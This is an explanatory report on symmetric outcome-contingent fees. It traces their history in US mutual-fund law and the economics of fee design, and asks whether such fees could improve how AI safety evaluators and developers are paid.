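# Symmetric outcome-contingent payment for AI safety evaluators and developers

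## What is symmetric payment, and how are AI evaluators and developers paid now?

Symmetric payment ties pay to results and lets it fall as far as it can rise. The two sides agree on a base sum and a benchmark, which is a reference result such as the return on a share index. A result above the benchmark raises pay above the base, and a result equally far below the benchmark lowers pay by the same amount. Since 1970, US law has required performance fees on most mutual funds to take this form, called a fulcrum fee. By analogy, a fulcrum fee might give the people who build and test AI systems a reason to take more care over safety. There seems to be no published proposal for one in AI, and the best-developed proposals for paying AI evaluators mainly use pooled funds and payment by milestone instead.

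A fund adviser with a symmetric fee might earn a base of 100, plus 10 for each percentage point by which the fund beats its index, or minus 10 for each point by which it trails. A flat fee would stay at 100. A bonus-only fee would add the same 10 per point when the fund beat its index but subtract nothing when it trailed.

| Result against the benchmark | Flat fee | Bonus-only fee | Symmetric fee |
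|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points above | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| 1 point above | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Level | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 point below | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 3 points below | 100 | 100 | 70 |

The symmetric fee is 100 + 10 × (r − b), where r is the fund's result and b is the benchmark. The bonus-only fee uses the same formula but counts r − b as zero when it is negative. Suppose the fund finishes three points above the index one year and three below it the next, so that it roughly matches the index over the two years. The flat and symmetric fees both total 200. The bonus-only fee totals 230, so the investors pay extra for swings that didn't benefit them. Under the symmetric formula, however, an adviser 12 points below the index would owe the investors 20. A contract therefore needs a floor on the fee and, to keep the symmetry, a matching cap, such as 50 and 150.

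### What the payer cannot see

Payers tie money to results partly because they cannot see how much care the paid party takes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a developer hires an outside firm to find out whether a new model would help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, and the firm reports that it found nothing alarming. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have stopped after a dozen prompts. The report can read the same in both cases, and under a flat fee the firm is paid the same amount.

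The problem differs for each paid party. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test or audit its AI systems or safety practices, and the payer cannot see whether their reports are thorough and candid. Red-teamers attack a system, with permission, to find its failures. A red-teamer who finds a flaw can show it, so the payer has reason to doubt the work mainly when the search finds nothing. Developers are the firms that build the systems, together with their staff, and their payer is hard even to identify. Customers and investors supply the money, but much of the harm from a careless release could fall on people who never bought the developer's products.

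### Who pays the evaluators

Most of the tests that developers cite are their own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary mapping from 2026, covers 75 public system cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. It traces every evaluation in those cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same outside evaluators recur across developers, and some take money from developers whose models they help to assess. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports these evaluators, and it is more concentrated than chance alone would produce.

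The mapping covers only the funding links that evaluators and funders disclose, so any hidden payments would make the outside evaluators look more independent than they are. It also counts entries in documents that the developers wrote, so it leaves out an evaluator's own report unless a card cites it. A simple count gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a month of testing.

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, is funded mostly by donations. A small part of its income comes from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. That is stricter than its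 earlier practice. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder Elizabeth Barnes said it was open to gifts from individual lab employees, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and that such gifts stayed below half of its funding. Barnes also listed the free model access among METR's conflicting incentives, which seems right because a developer that can withdraw access has some influence over an evaluator even if it gives it no money.

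Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend), charges its clients. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it asks for fair market value and refuses work "where compensation is contingent upon the outcome of our work". It also declines separate grants or investments from companies that it evaluates, and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Philanthropy helped it get started, including a grant of $2,178,700 recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It had raised money from investors and was building tools to monitor AI agents, which it planned to sell first to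 companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents. Some of those customers could be companies whose models it evaluates.

Other evaluators also draw on several funding sources. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks some firms to cover the costs of an assessment and does other assessments without payment. It never accepts funding that depends on its results. Epoch AI's *Support us* describes industry partnerships for which Epoch charges at least as much as consultants do. Epoch also holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, so its reserves gain a little when the industry does well.

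A developer is now providing much larger sums. In September 2026 Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic conceded that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". It will pay Accenture, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

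Governments fund some AI evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, among the few public bodies that evaluate frontier models. The UK institute also funds other organizations, including METR. Philanthropic grants are usually smaller and shorter than government funding. In a call for proposals with an April 2025 deadline, Open Philanthropy expected to give $200,000 to $5 million per project, over six months to two years.

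From 2028, the Illinois law SB 315 will require large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" for an independent audit (quoted in Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). These developers will therefore have to pay their auditors, even though the auditors must be financially independent of the frontier companies.

### Proposals to pay evaluators differently

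Reformers have mostly tried to make the financial link between developers and evaluators less direct. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable to sustain the field, and that frontier companies should pay into a common fund. There is a small voluntary precedent. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic partners set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research, including independent evaluations, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

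*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed scheme. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a pool, and a separate administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it in stages: when it finishes collecting data, when it delivers evidence that others can inspect, and when it submits the final assessment. The administrator would accept the work if certified people did it and followed a plan approved in advance. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

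The scheme addresses moral hazard by trying to make an evaluator's care visible through the plan, the evidence package and later quality reviews, whereas paying by results rewards something that correlates with care. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and could lose its licence if its record were bad enough. Its pay can therefore fall below the agreed fee because of poor procedure, but can never rise above it. An evaluator that followed an approved plan exactly but missed a serious danger would still be paid in full.

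### Red-teamers and developers

Red-teamers may be in-house staff, who draw a salary, or outsiders, who may work for a fee or for a bounty, which is a payment for each valid flaw they find. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop held that year, where the head of Microsoft's AI red team spoke about her in-house group and OpenAI's representative described a network of outside red-teamers whom the company calls on to look for new risks. The workshop's organisers saw bounties as an established part of software security that general-purpose AI still lacked, although an executive of the bounty company HackerOne said that its programmes had already made AI models safer. A bounty is bonus-only pay with a base of zero, so a hunter who finds no valid flaw loses time but owes no money.

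Developers get their money by selling access to their models and raising capital from investors. Their staff often hold equity on top of a salary. Equity can fall as well as rise, so it is partly symmetric, like a fulcrum fee, but it tracks the company's value, which may have little to do with its safety record. The usual view is that outside evaluators should hold no such equity, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes this a condition of independence.

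### Paying for the verdict and paying for the outcome

An evaluator's verdict is what it concludes about a system, for example that the system is safe to release. The outcome is what later happens, for example whether a defined incident occurs within a year. Symmetric payment could help only if the verdict and the outcome are kept separate.

If an evaluator earns 110 for concluding that a system is safe and 90 for concluding that it is not, the fee is symmetric around a base of 100, but it is still a bribe to conclude that the system is safe. Swapping the amounts would make it a bribe to conclude that the system is unsafe. Symmetry doesn't help in either case, because the pay depends on a conclusion that the evaluator writes.

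The evaluator cannot choose the outcome. Suppose the fee is 110 if the verdict matches the outcome and 90 if it doesn't. A verdict of "safe" then earns 110 only if the year passes without an incident, so the evaluator has some reason to find out whether it will. Paying 110 for any year without an incident, whatever the verdict, would mostly reward evaluators for finding safe clients. Even a fee that depends on the match may not reward accuracy. If incidents are rare, an evaluator who always answers "safe" without running a test will nearly always collect 110. And if a verdict of "unsafe" stops the release, nobody learns whether it was right.

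A flat fee does not fully avoid the first problem either. Kalkar and colleagues point out that when developers can shop around, evaluators have an incentive to be lenient to win repeat business. Suppose the fee is a flat 100, and the developer rehires the evaluator nine times in ten after a favourable report but only five times in ten after a critical one. The favourable report is then worth 40 more in expected fees next year, twice the gap of 20 between the two verdicts in the crude bribe above, although nothing about this difference is written in the contract. Donations may create the opposite incentive. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that frightening findings about a model's abilities attract media attention, which pushes evaluators towards tests that might produce them. Leicht adds that developers can benefit from such findings too, because they show that the model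 is capable. This argument is based on incentives, not measurements, but it is a reason to doubt that independence from developers makes an evaluator neutral.

Evaluators' present rules may not allow payment by outcome. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, has proposed minimum conditions for independent work that cover contingent compensation, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Apollo Research refuses pay that depends on "the outcome of our work", and SecureBio refuses pay that depends on its results. The natural reading is that both mean the verdict they reach. But a fee for accuracy depends on that verdict as well as on later events, so a strict reader would probably say that it breaks both rules. The pooled fund of Kalkar and colleagues would rule out such a fee. To stay impartial, its administrator would never see the findings, so it could not pay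 for their accuracy. Apollo asks for a market-rate fee only until the field matures to a point where "other mechanisms may be promising", but it does not say which ones.

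## Why did US law allow only symmetric performance fees for mutual funds?

In 1970, Congress settled on the symmetric fee as a compromise between banning performance fees at mutual funds and letting fund advisers set their own terms. It had banned performance fees for most other clients thirty years earlier. *Performance Based Advisory Compensation*, a chapter in a 1992 report by Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) staff, recounts this history. In the 1930s, performance fees typically added a bonus for gains to the adviser's usual pay, with no penalty for losses. Some investment companies gave their advisers a share of profits, usually 25%. An adviser with that share who made a bet with investors' money would receive a $500,000 performance fee if the bet gained $2 million and no performance fee if it lost $2 million.

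The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 therefore barred registered advisers from taking a share of a client's capital gains. Congress was also worried about advisers who told some clients to buy a security and others to sell it, so that they could take a share of someone's gains whichever way the price moved. A fee that also fell with losses would have made this unprofitable, since the adviser would have lost about as much on the losing accounts as it earned on the winning ones. According to the SEC staff, Congress acted more because of the nature of these contracts than because of evidence of abuse.

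The ban left a large gap by exempting contracts with investment companies, the pooled vehicles that include mutual funds. The industry had argued that performance fees aligned the interests of managers and investors, and that disclosure to shareholders was protection enough. Oddly, the ban protected rich clients with private accounts but not small savers in mutual funds.

Disclosure was a weak safeguard for that saver. Manges (1973), in *The Investment Company Amendments Act of 1970*, pointed out that the adviser had usually helped set up the fund and then dominated its board, so the adviser and the fund might not bargain over the fee at arm's length. More money was also at stake, because the industry had grown from $1 billion to $50 billion in thirty years.

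In 1966 the SEC recommended closing the gap. Its report gave no specific examples of abuse, but the SEC later sent Congress figures on the 137 investment companies that had performance fees. Of these, 48 had bonuses but no penalties, and another 45 had possible rewards substantially greater than the penalties, so about two-thirds of the contracts favoured the adviser. These figures cover only the contract terms and don't establish that the advisers took more risk.

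Congress extended the ban to investment companies in December 1970 but made an exception for the fulcrum fee, accepting that some performance fees could be useful. One reason, according to Manges, is that an adviser paid a percentage of assets can raise its income by selling more fund shares, whereas a performance fee gives it a reason to concentrate on the investments. According to the committee reports, requiring symmetry would protect shareholders from arrangements that gave managers "a direct pecuniary interest in pursuing high risk investment policies".

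### What the law requires

Section 205(b)(2) of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Investment advisory contracts*, sets the conditions. The fee must depend on the fund's assets, averaged over a specified period, and must rise and fall in proportion to the fund's performance against "an appropriate index of securities prices". Increases and decreases must both be measured from the fulcrum, which is the fee the adviser earns when the fund exactly matches the index. Otherwise, an adviser could set its base fee as the fee for trailing the index by five points, and then collect a bonus for only matching it.

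The SEC soon had to work out the details. It reviewed every performance fee in force on 3 January 1972 and found them at 103 of 999 investment companies. Many of the old unfair terms were gone, but others remained, and the SEC examined them in *Factors to Be Considered in Connection with Investment Company Advisory Contracts* (1972).

An adviser could pick an index that was easy to beat, so the SEC told fund directors to choose one that resembled the fund's holdings. A fund that owned a broad range of shares could not measure itself against a few large "blue chip" companies. The SEC also ruled out averages that weight companies by price per share. A company that grows and then splits its shares loses weight in such an average, which makes the average a poor record of growth.

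Even a suitable index could be too easy to beat if the comparison left out dividends. The SEC's *Survey of Investment Company Incentive Fee Arrangements* (1972) found that 76 of the 103 contracts ignored both the dividends that the fund paid and those on the shares in the index. Leaving out both usually helped the adviser, because the funds paid lower dividends on average than the companies in the indices. Rule 205-1, which the SEC adopted in August 1972, required dividends to be counted in both the fund's performance and the index's.

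In the rule's own worked example, reproduced by FindLaw, the S&P 500 index of large US companies rose from 92.15 to 102.09 during 1971, a gain of 10.8%. Reinvested dividends added 3.21 index points, which brought the full return to 14.3%. A fund that paid no dividends and grew by 12% would have beaten the index by 1.2 percentage points if the index's dividends were ignored, but trailed it by 2.3 if they were counted, so counting them would have turned its adviser's bonus into a penalty.

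### The size of the fund

The adjustment is a percentage of the fund's assets, so an adviser can also gain from when those assets are measured. Suppose a fund beats its index for five years while new investors join, and its assets grow steadily from $100 million to $500 million. A bonus of 0.5% is $2.5 million if based on the final assets, but $1.5 million if based on the five-year average. The fund then trails its index for five years and shrinks steadily back to $100 million as investors leave. A penalty of 0.5% costs the adviser $0.5 million based on the final assets, but $1.5 million based on the average. Although the bonus and penalty percentages are equal, an adviser who uses the final assets gains a net $2 million over the ten years.

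Rule 205-2, adopted in November 1972, prevents this by requiring the fund to average its assets over the same period in which it measures performance. It makes one exception, for contracts with a rolling period, such as the latest 36 months, in which each new month replaces the oldest. Under these contracts, the base fee may depend on recent assets, but the performance adjustment must still use average assets over the whole period.

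Several advisers calculated these fees incorrectly. Bridgeway Capital Management, a Houston firm, measured three funds' performance over rolling five-year periods and charged the resulting rate on the current month's assets. Because the funds were growing fast and mostly beating their benchmarks, this method overcharged them by about $4.4 million, nearly $4 million of it at a single fund, according to the SEC's *Bridgeway Capital Management, Inc. and John Noland Ryan Montgomery* (2004). Bridgeway agreed to repay the money with interest and to pay a $200,000 penalty, and its founder paid another $50,000. Neither admitted nor denied the findings. Disclosure didn't protect investors here either, since Bridgeway had described its method accurately in its contracts and prospectuses.

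Putnam, a larger firm, overcharged one fund by about $1.3 million between 1997 and 2004 because it measured performance over 36 months but calculated the fee adjustment on the fund's average assets in the following quarter. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Putnam Investment Management, LLC* (2006), the fund generally grew and beat its index until mid-2002, then generally shrank and trailed it, much as in the example above. The adjustment could never exceed 0.07% of assets in either direction, so even a very small symmetric fee can lead to overcharging if it is calculated on the wrong assets.

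Putnam was one of five firms that agreed in 2006 to repay a total of $7.4 million, including interest, according to Financial Planning's *Fee Settlements Won't Shake Investors*. Dreyfus had the largest overcharge, which the SEC put at more than $2.9 million across two funds. Putnam said it had calculated the fees in good faith and had not known its method broke the rules. That is plausible, since Putnam followed a contract that shareholders had approved. The cases are probably better evidence that symmetric fees are hard to calculate than that advisers set out to cheat.

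### Timing and luck

An adviser free to choose the dates could make almost any record look good. The statute sets no minimum period, but the SEC held that the duty of directors and advisers to act in the fund's interest required a period long enough to give a reasonable picture of the adviser's work. It treated a year as the sensible minimum, and all 103 funds already met that standard. A rolling period also lets the adviser collect its fee every month or quarter while each payment still reflects a year or more of results. With a fixed period, the adviser has to wait until the end for anything above the minimum fee.

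The start and end of a contract needed their own rules. At the start, the SEC allowed performance fees to count only results from after the contract took effect. Otherwise, a fund that had beaten its index for 18 months could adopt a performance fee based on the latest 36 months. Its adviser could then match the index for the next 18 months and still collect a bonus for results already known when the contract began.

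Conversely, an adviser might ask halfway through a poor year to cancel the performance fee and return to a flat one, which would bring back the "one way street" that Congress had just banned. The SEC therefore allowed the adviser only the lower of the two fees until the original period ended. For a rolling contract, the adviser also had to give notice of at least half the measuring period.

A symmetric fee could still reward or penalise a manager for luck. Some contracts paid the maximum bonus for even the smallest lead over the index. Others measured the lead as a percentage of the index's own return, so a fund that gained 3% while the index gained 1% had "outperformed" by 200%. The SEC preferred to measure the lead in percentage points. It also favoured fees that either stayed the same within a band around the index (a "null zone") or changed only slightly for small differences.

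SEC staff calculated that, for a typical fund measured against the S&P 500 over one year, the gap between the fund's return and the index's had to be at least ten percentage points to give a 90% probability that the maximum fee adjustment was not due to chance. Small or concentrated funds needed a wider gap. The SEC called this a rule of thumb and did not impose it, and many contracts reached their maximum adjustment well before ten points. Even with daily prices and an index published by someone else, a year of data separates skill from luck only when the gap is large. A payer who judged an AI evaluator by whether a serious incident occurred within a year would have far less evidence.

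### Does symmetry keep fees high?

The law firm Simpson Thacher raised a different objection in its Registered Funds Alert (2019), arguing that symmetry makes investors pay too much for ordinary results. It began with a fund that charges a base fee of 1% of assets. The fee rises or falls by 0.25 percentage points when the fund beats or trails its index by more than five points, and by 0.5 percentage points when the gap is more than ten. If the fund holds $1 billion, the adviser earns $10 million for roughly matching the index, $12.5 million for beating it by seven points and $7.5 million for trailing it by seven. When the gap is more than ten points, the adviser earns $15 million for beating the index and $5 million for trailing it.

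The firm compared this schedule with a leaner symmetric fee and with a bonus-only fee of the kind that it wanted Congress to allow:

| Fund against its index | Symmetric, 1% base | Symmetric, 0.625% base | Bonus-only, 0.25% base |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 points above | 1.50% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| 5 to 10 points above | 1.25% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Within 5 points | 1.00% | 0.625% | 0.25% |
| 5 to 10 points below | 0.75% | 0% | 0.25% |
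| More than 10 points below | 0.50% | 0% | 0.25% |

The middle column shows the lowest symmetric fee that still pays 1.25% for success. A symmetric fee with base B and largest adjustment A runs from B − A to B + A. An adviser is unlikely to accept a fee below zero, so A cannot be larger than B, and the top fee cannot be more than twice the base. An adviser who wants 1.25% in a good year must therefore charge at least 0.625% in an average one. Index funds, which copy the index, typically charge between 0.05% and 0.25%, and some charge less. In an average year, an investor in the symmetric fund therefore pays several times as much for about the same return.

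The arithmetic is right, and it matters a lot in a market where investors can buy an average result for almost nothing. But Congress required symmetry to remove a reason for advisers to gamble with investors' money, and low fees were a separate concern. Under the bonus-only schedule, the year's fee is 0.25% whether the fund trails its index by one percentage point or by thirty, so an adviser who is already behind loses no further pay that year by taking a bigger risk.

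Registered Funds Alert answered this too. The adviser would have to make up any shortfall from the past twelve quarters before earning another bonus, and contracts could also require it to return pay that later results did not justify. The firm argued that such terms, which private funds have used for decades, discourage reckless bets just as effectively as a fulcrum fee. They would help, but the duty to make up a shortfall deters only an adviser who expects to stay and earn later bonuses. One who closes the fund, or waits until the bad quarters fall outside the twelve-quarter window, escapes much of the penalty. The SEC's rules on cancelled contracts dealt with a similar escape in 1972.

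European regulators have accepted something close to the firm's proposal. Funds sold to the public there may charge bonus-only fees, but the manager must generally make up earlier underperformance first.

### Who is exempt, and who uses the fee

US law also allows bonus-only fees for wealthy clients. Rule 205-3, from 1985, let advisers charge them to clients with at least $500,000 under the adviser's management or a net worth above $1 million. The SEC presumed that such clients had the experience to judge the terms and the money to bear the risk. At first it also regulated the contracts, for instance by making advisers subtract losses from gains over at least a year. It dropped those conditions in *Exemption To Allow Investment Advisers To Charge Fees Based Upon a Share* (1998), where it conceded that the arguments for and against performance fees gave "no definitive answers" about their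 effects.

The SEC has since raised the thresholds several times for inflation. Its *Order Approving Adjustment for Inflation of the Dollar Amount Tests* (2026) set them at $1.4 million under management or a net worth above $2.7 million, effective 29 June 2026. The symmetry requirement thus protects clients who are not expected to negotiate for themselves.

Few fund advisers have wanted symmetric fees. Figures sent to Congress showed 137 funds with performance fees, but the number had fallen to 103 by January 1972, just after the new law took effect. Perhaps some advisers had liked performance fees only while they carried no penalty for poor performance. Manges predicted in 1973 that the difficulty of applying rule 205-2 might deter others.

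The industry grew much faster than the use of these fees. About a tenth of investment companies had them in January 1972. In 2006 an executive at the fund-data company Lipper told Financial Planning that only about 3% of roughly 9,000 US mutual funds, holding 7% of the industry's assets, had them. Some were very large, such as Fidelity's $45 billion Magellan Fund. Mercer Bullard, the founder of a shareholder group, supported performance fees but feared that their cost and complexity would make firms more reluctant to use them.

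Fulcrum fees began a modest revival in 2017, as managers looked for ways to compete with index funds. Two years later, Registered Funds Alert still called fulcrum-fee funds rare and doubted that any adviser would think it sound business to risk earning nothing. But the SEC found in 1972 that advisers to 21 of the 103 funds had accepted fees that could fall to zero. The law has never required performance fees, and most advisers have chosen to charge a flat percentage of assets.

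## Why should symmetry discourage gambling, and when does it fail to?

Congress required symmetric fees because it expected one-sided bonuses to make fund advisers gamble. To see why, let x be the result, B the benchmark, a the base pay, and b the change in pay for each point by which x differs from B.

- Symmetric pay = a + b(x − B)
- Bonus-only pay = a + b · max(0, x − B)
- Symmetric pay with a cap and floor = a + b · max(−c, min(c, x − B))

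Here "max" means the larger of two numbers and "min" means the smaller. When pay has a cap and floor, c is the largest gap that still affects pay.

Suppose b is 1, and an adviser who is level with the benchmark can take a gamble that is equally likely to add 10 to the result or subtract 10 from it. On average, investors gain nothing from the gamble. Under the symmetric formula, the adviser gains or loses 10, which also averages to zero. Under the bonus-only formula, the adviser gains either 10 or nothing, and so gains 5 on average by gambling.

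A cap and floor change how the gamble affects expected pay for anyone who doesn't start at the base. The table shows expected pay relative to the base, without and then with the gamble, when c is 4.

| Starting point | Symmetric | Bonus-only | Symmetric with cap and floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 below the benchmark | −4 → −4 | 0 → 3 | −4 → 0 |
| Level | 0 → 0 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 0 |
| 4 above the benchmark | 4 → 4 | 4 → 7 | 4 → 0 |

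An adviser whose result is 4 below the benchmark is already at the fee's floor. Losing the gamble costs nothing more, and winning it lifts the result to 6 above the benchmark, which pays the maximum of 4. An adviser who is 4 above can gain nothing from the gamble and could lose 8. The capped symmetric fee therefore rewards risk after bad results and caution after good ones. For the adviser who is behind, the gamble is worth 4 under this fee, compared with 3 under the bonus-only fee. Even an adviser who starts level would profit on average from a lopsided gamble, such as one that gains 4 nineteen times in twenty and otherwise loses 76, because the fee can fall by only 4.

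### When is a straight line the best contract?

Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, proved a general version of this argument. In their model, an agent works, privately sees how the work is turning out, and can then add noise to the final result without changing its average. On a graph of pay against results, a straight line between any two points on the pay curve shows the average pay the agent can get by gambling between those two results. An agent who cares only about average pay will therefore gamble wherever such a line passes above the curve. This happens around the benchmark in a bonus-only contract, and anywhere below the cap in a capped one.

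The payer can do at least as well with a pay curve that never bends upwards, which gives the agent no reason to gamble. Barron and colleagues showed that the best such curve is a straight line if the agent cares only about average pay and has limited liability (a cap on losses).

If gambling were not a concern, the cheapest way to motivate an agent who cannot pay large penalties would be to offer a lot of money for very good results and little for anything else. The threat of gambling rules that out. Preventing gambling with straight-line pay also weakens the incentive to perform well, because pay must not reach its floor until the worst possible result. If results could range from −100 to 100 and pay could move by only 4 in either direction, b, the pay for each extra point of performance, would have to fall from 1 to 0.04, leaving the agent with almost no reward for improving.

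A bonus can again be the best contract under a different assumption about risk. Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, also studied managers with limited liability who care only about average pay. Their managers choose among portfolios in which one level of risk gives the best average return, so taking more or less risk costs the investor money. In the model of Barron and colleagues, adding noise doesn't lower the average return. Palomino and Prat found that the best contract pays a fixed sum if the return exceeds a threshold and nothing otherwise.

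That contract can lead the manager to take too much risk or too little. If straying from the best level of risk reduces returns a lot, the investor sets a high threshold and the manager takes too much risk. If it reduces them only a little, the investor sets a low threshold and the manager takes too little. This counterintuitive result arises because the investor anticipates the manager's response when setting the threshold.

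### How a cap and floor make a symmetric fee resemble a bonus

In practice, symmetric fees have limits. *Incentive Fees and Mutual Funds* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 2002) found that every US mutual fund that charged a performance fee set a cap and a floor on it, and showed that such a fee is equivalent to a bonus with a ceiling.

Their example is a fund with a 1% fee. The fee rises or falls by 0.10 percentage points for each point by which the fund beats or trails its index, up to a gap of four points, so it runs from 0.6% to 1.4%. Now describe the same fee as a base of 0.6% plus a bonus. The bonus is 0.10 percentage points for each point above a new benchmark, set four points below the index, and the total cannot exceed 1.4%. A fund that trails the index by four points pays 0.6% under either description. One that matches the index pays 0.6% + 0.4% = 1%, and one that leads by four points pays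 0.6% + 0.8% = 1.4%. In the notation above:

a + b · max(−c, min(c, x − B)) = (a − bc) + b · min(2c, max(0, x − (B − c)))

So despite the ban on bonus-only fees, advisers can still charge something very close to one. The capped symmetric contract differs in having a ceiling and a lower point at which the fee stops falling. In an ordinary bonus-only contract, that point is the benchmark, where a typical fund is likely to be. In the capped symmetric contract, it is four points lower, so an adviser near the index has no reason to take a small, even gamble. The protection depends on how wide the limits are compared with the range of results the adviser can produce. A four-point limit is wide for a fund that closely tracks its index but narrow for one that holds twenty small companies.

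Elton and colleagues predicted from this shape, as in the gamble example, that managers near the floor would take more risk and managers well above the benchmark would move closer to the index to lock in their gains. Only evidence from real funds can show whether managers behave this way.

Some performance fees also change in steps rather than continuously, as they did at 30 of the 108 US funds that charged them in 1999. Each step creates a small reason to gamble, because a manager whose fund is just short of it can gain a lot from a small rise in performance and lose little from a small fall.

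Even a symmetric fee may not make a fund adviser's income symmetric. Advisers earn a percentage of assets, and Elton and colleagues cite several studies showing that investors move money into funds that beat an index much faster than they withdraw it from funds that trail one. A good year therefore raises future fees by more than a bad year lowers them. An AI evaluator with a symmetric fee could face the same imbalance if a striking success won it more clients than a failure lost it.

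### Can the manager undo the contract?

Economists have disagreed for decades about whether symmetric fees are better for investors overall. Starks (1987), in *Performance Incentive Fees*, found that a symmetric contract aligned the manager's interests with the investor's better than a bonus contract did, though it might still leave some agency costs, the losses investors bear because managers pursue their own interests. Her analysis assumed a restricted mean-variance world, where people judge a portfolio only by its average return and how widely its returns vary. That setting suits a question about gambling, but it treats a rare disaster and a series of ordinary ups and downs as equivalent if their averages and variances match.

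Admati and Pfleiderer (1997), in *Does It All Add Up?*, argued against using benchmarks in managers' pay at all. They found that the usual benchmark-adjusted pay generally shares risk badly, leads managers to choose the wrong portfolio for the investor, and doesn't help to make managers work harder or to screen out uninformed ones.

The most surprising result is that giving a manager a larger stake in gains and losses doesn't encourage more effort if the manager can change the size of a bet. Suppose a manager earns 10% of the fund's gains and losses, and wants to personally bear the risk of a $1 million position in a stock. The manager buys $10 million of it for the fund. If the investor doubles the manager's stake to 20%, hoping for more careful research, the manager buys $5 million instead. The manager's own gains and losses stay the same, and so does the reward for learning more about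 the stock.

Gómez and Sharma (2003), in *Portfolio delegation under short-selling constraints*, set out the algebra. The manager's best position is

position = (e × y) / (r × s)

where y is the private signal about the share, e is the effort behind the signal, r is the manager's aversion to risk, and s is the manager's share of the fund's result. Multiplying the position by s gives the manager's personal exposure, which is e × y / r. The share s has dropped out, so changing it cannot affect the effort that the manager chooses.

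This derivation assumes that the manager can trade without limits, but most fund managers cannot. Gómez and Sharma cite research in which about 70% of mutual funds reported that they did not permit short-selling (selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall in price), and more than 90% did not permit buying with borrowed money. When Gómez and Sharma added a limit on short-selling to the model, effort rose with the manager's share. A manager with a small share needs a very large position to make good use of a strong signal and may run into the limit, which makes research less worthwhile. A larger share gives the manager the same personal exposure from a smaller position, so the limit matters less.

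*Portfolio Performance and Agency* (Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter, 2009) goes further by letting the contract restrict what the manager may trade. If the investor can see the manager's signal but not the effort behind it, the best contract under the paper's assumptions gives the manager a share of the fund plus a share of its excess return over a benchmark. If the signal is hidden too, the manager can partly escape the contract's incentives by understating the signal and trading timidly, so the contract must also reward trading boldly on strong signals.

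The undoing argument therefore applies less well to real funds than it first appears. It may apply even less well to AI evaluators, because an evaluator has no obvious way to halve the size of a verdict when the stakes double.

Admati and Pfleiderer's objection that benchmarks lead managers to choose the wrong portfolio doesn't depend on effort. The investor cares about the fund's total result, while the manager cares about its lead over the index. Buell (1996) reported Pfleiderer's comparison with a contractor who bids a fixed price for a house with wood panelling. If the price of wood rises by half, the contractor must skimp on the panelling or lose money. A contractor who had to build an identical house to live in would make the choices that the client wants. A plain share of the fund's value gives the manager a similar incentive, which a benchmark removes. According to Buell, Admati and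 Pfleiderer estimated that this distortion could waste 20% to 50% of the value of a manager's information.

### The case for bonuses

Where a linear fee fails to motivate effort, a nonlinear one might do better. Li and Tiwari (2008), in *Incentive Contracts in Delegated Portfolio Management*, allowed a contract to combine a fixed sum, a share of the fund, a symmetric fee and a bonus-only fee. They found that, with a suitable benchmark, the best contract always includes a bonus-only fee. When they fitted the model to data on US stock funds, the manager produced over 90% more information with this fee than under the best contract without it.

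Their result assumes that effort is hidden and that the manager can adjust the portfolio freely, so the symmetric part suffers from the undoing problem. The result also depends heavily on the benchmark, which must follow the manager's style of investing closely enough to strip out movements that the manager cannot control. If it doesn't, the bonus backfires, because the manager does better by saving the effort and hoping for luck. In AI, a payer would struggle to find any benchmark that separated the effects of an evaluator's care from events outside the evaluator's control.

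Das and Sundaram (2001), in *Fee Speech*, also supported bonus-only fees, but for a different reason. In an earlier version of the paper, they agreed with the concern in Congress that bonus-only fees lead to more risk-taking than symmetric fees, and to a worse choice of risk. But fees also divide risk between adviser and investor, and can signal the adviser's quality. An adviser who expects to beat the index has more to gain from a performance fee than one who doesn't, so investors may learn something from the terms an adviser offers. Das and Sundaram modeled all these effects together and found that investors were often better off with bonus-only fees. The result depends on investors having no other way to tell good advisers from bad.

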